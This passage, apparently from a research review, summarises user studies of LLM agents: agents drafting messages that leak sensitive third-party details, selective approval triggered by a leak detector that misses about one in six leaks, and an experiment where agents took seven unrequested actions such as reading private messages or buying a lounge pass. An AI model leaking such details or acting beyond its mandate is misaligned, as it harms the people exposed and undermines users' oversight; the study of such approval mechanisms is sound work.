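Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this with 300 people in the United States. Each was assigned one of six PrivacyLens scenarios, such as replying to a friend who wants help with a job application. Participants wrote their own message, then read one from an agent and chose between them or said both were good. The researchers had picked agent messages that contained every detail the dataset marks as sensitive. In the job scenario, the agent's message revealed another candidate's traumatic experience. The researchers did not mention privacy until after the choice, when they asked participants to rate how harmful disclosing each detail would be.

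Participants' own messages disclosed an average of 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. When they compared their message with the agent's, 48% preferred the agent's or found both good. The messages they chose disclosed an average of 55.0% of the harmful details, or 38.4% if "both are good" does not count as accepting the agent's message. Only 28.3% rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Many of the others were thinking about tone and wording, so some of them avoided the leak without intending to.

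The agents ran on older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study doesn't show how often agents leak today. Its evidence about people is less dated. People may do worse in ordinary use, where they have no draft of their own to compare and most messages contain no leak.

Participants also considered some leaks about other people fairly harmless. They rated a therapist's public post about a patient's recovery as less harmful than the exposure of their own money troubles or travel plans. The scenarios differed in other ways too. Still, if an agent had asked the therapist to approve the post, the therapist could easily have agreed, and the patient would have had no say.

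*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment by a team that included two of the same researchers. The 450 participants supplied real facts about themselves, including some they did not want the others in a group chat to know. An agent then took part in a simulated chat on their behalf. The experiment varied whether the agent had access to all of these facts, only the non-sensitive ones, or none, and whether it asked for approval before every message, only when a detector found something sensitive, or never.

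When the agent had access to everything, people whose agent asked only about risky messages were less worried about privacy and trusted it more than those whose agent always asked. They also felt more in control, even though they made fewer decisions. People whose agent never asked felt much the same as those whose agent always asked.

The evidence that selective asking helps people notice leaks is weaker. Of those whose agent had access to everything, 68% recognised that it had revealed something they had marked as sensitive, compared with 62% of those it always asked and 58% of those it never asked. With about 50 people in each group, the gap between 68% and 62% is three people and could easily be chance. All three groups saw the same kind of warning when the detector found something, but more than a third of participants still missed the leak.

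The detector gave only three false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 leaks, about one in six. An agent that asks the user only when such a detector raises an alarm will send the leaks it misses without asking. Users can therefore feel more in control than they are, although participants who experienced a missed warning reported lower trust.

### When approval is not agreement

Yan's experiment tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

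People in one group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model allowed the clear cases and asked people about the rest, including all seven excessive actions. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Who decides | Average number of questions | Excessive actions blocked |
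|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group that set its own rules had the weakest protection, because 114 of its 140 rules were set to "ask". When asked, these participants approved 67% of the excessive actions. For reading private messages, they approved 74%, compared with 35% in the group that decided everything. Part of this gap arises because ten of the 35 people who set rules had chosen "never" for private information, so those who were asked were more permissive. Across all 35, the agent read private messages for 54%, still clearly more than 35%.

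People may have wanted some of the actions they approved. Yan counts an action as excessive if the task did not require it, but a user might want an agent to check their bank account while it plans a trip budget. The three groups' decisions were also about equally consistent with the preferences they had stated beforehand.

Other approvals may not reflect users' preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. In the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, participants first selected the data they thought a task needed. They then agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they had wrongly selected it, and 38% of the time when they had correctly left it out. A predictor that learned from such answers would repeat the mistake.

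The asking formula assumed that users always answer correctly. If a share a of those who would object on reflection approve anyway, the expected cost of asking becomes

c + a × (1 − p) × L

In the uncertain case from the start of this section, withholding the detail without asking has an expected loss of 0.74. If 38% of objectors miss the problem, as in the group whose agent always asked, the expected loss from asking is 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.26 × 4, or about 0.60, so asking is still worthwhile. At 55%, the rate at which harmful details got through in the 2024 study, it rises to about 0.77. These rates are rough guides, because neither study directly measured the share of objectors who miss the problem. If that share is above about 52%, the agent would do less harm by leaving the detail out without asking.
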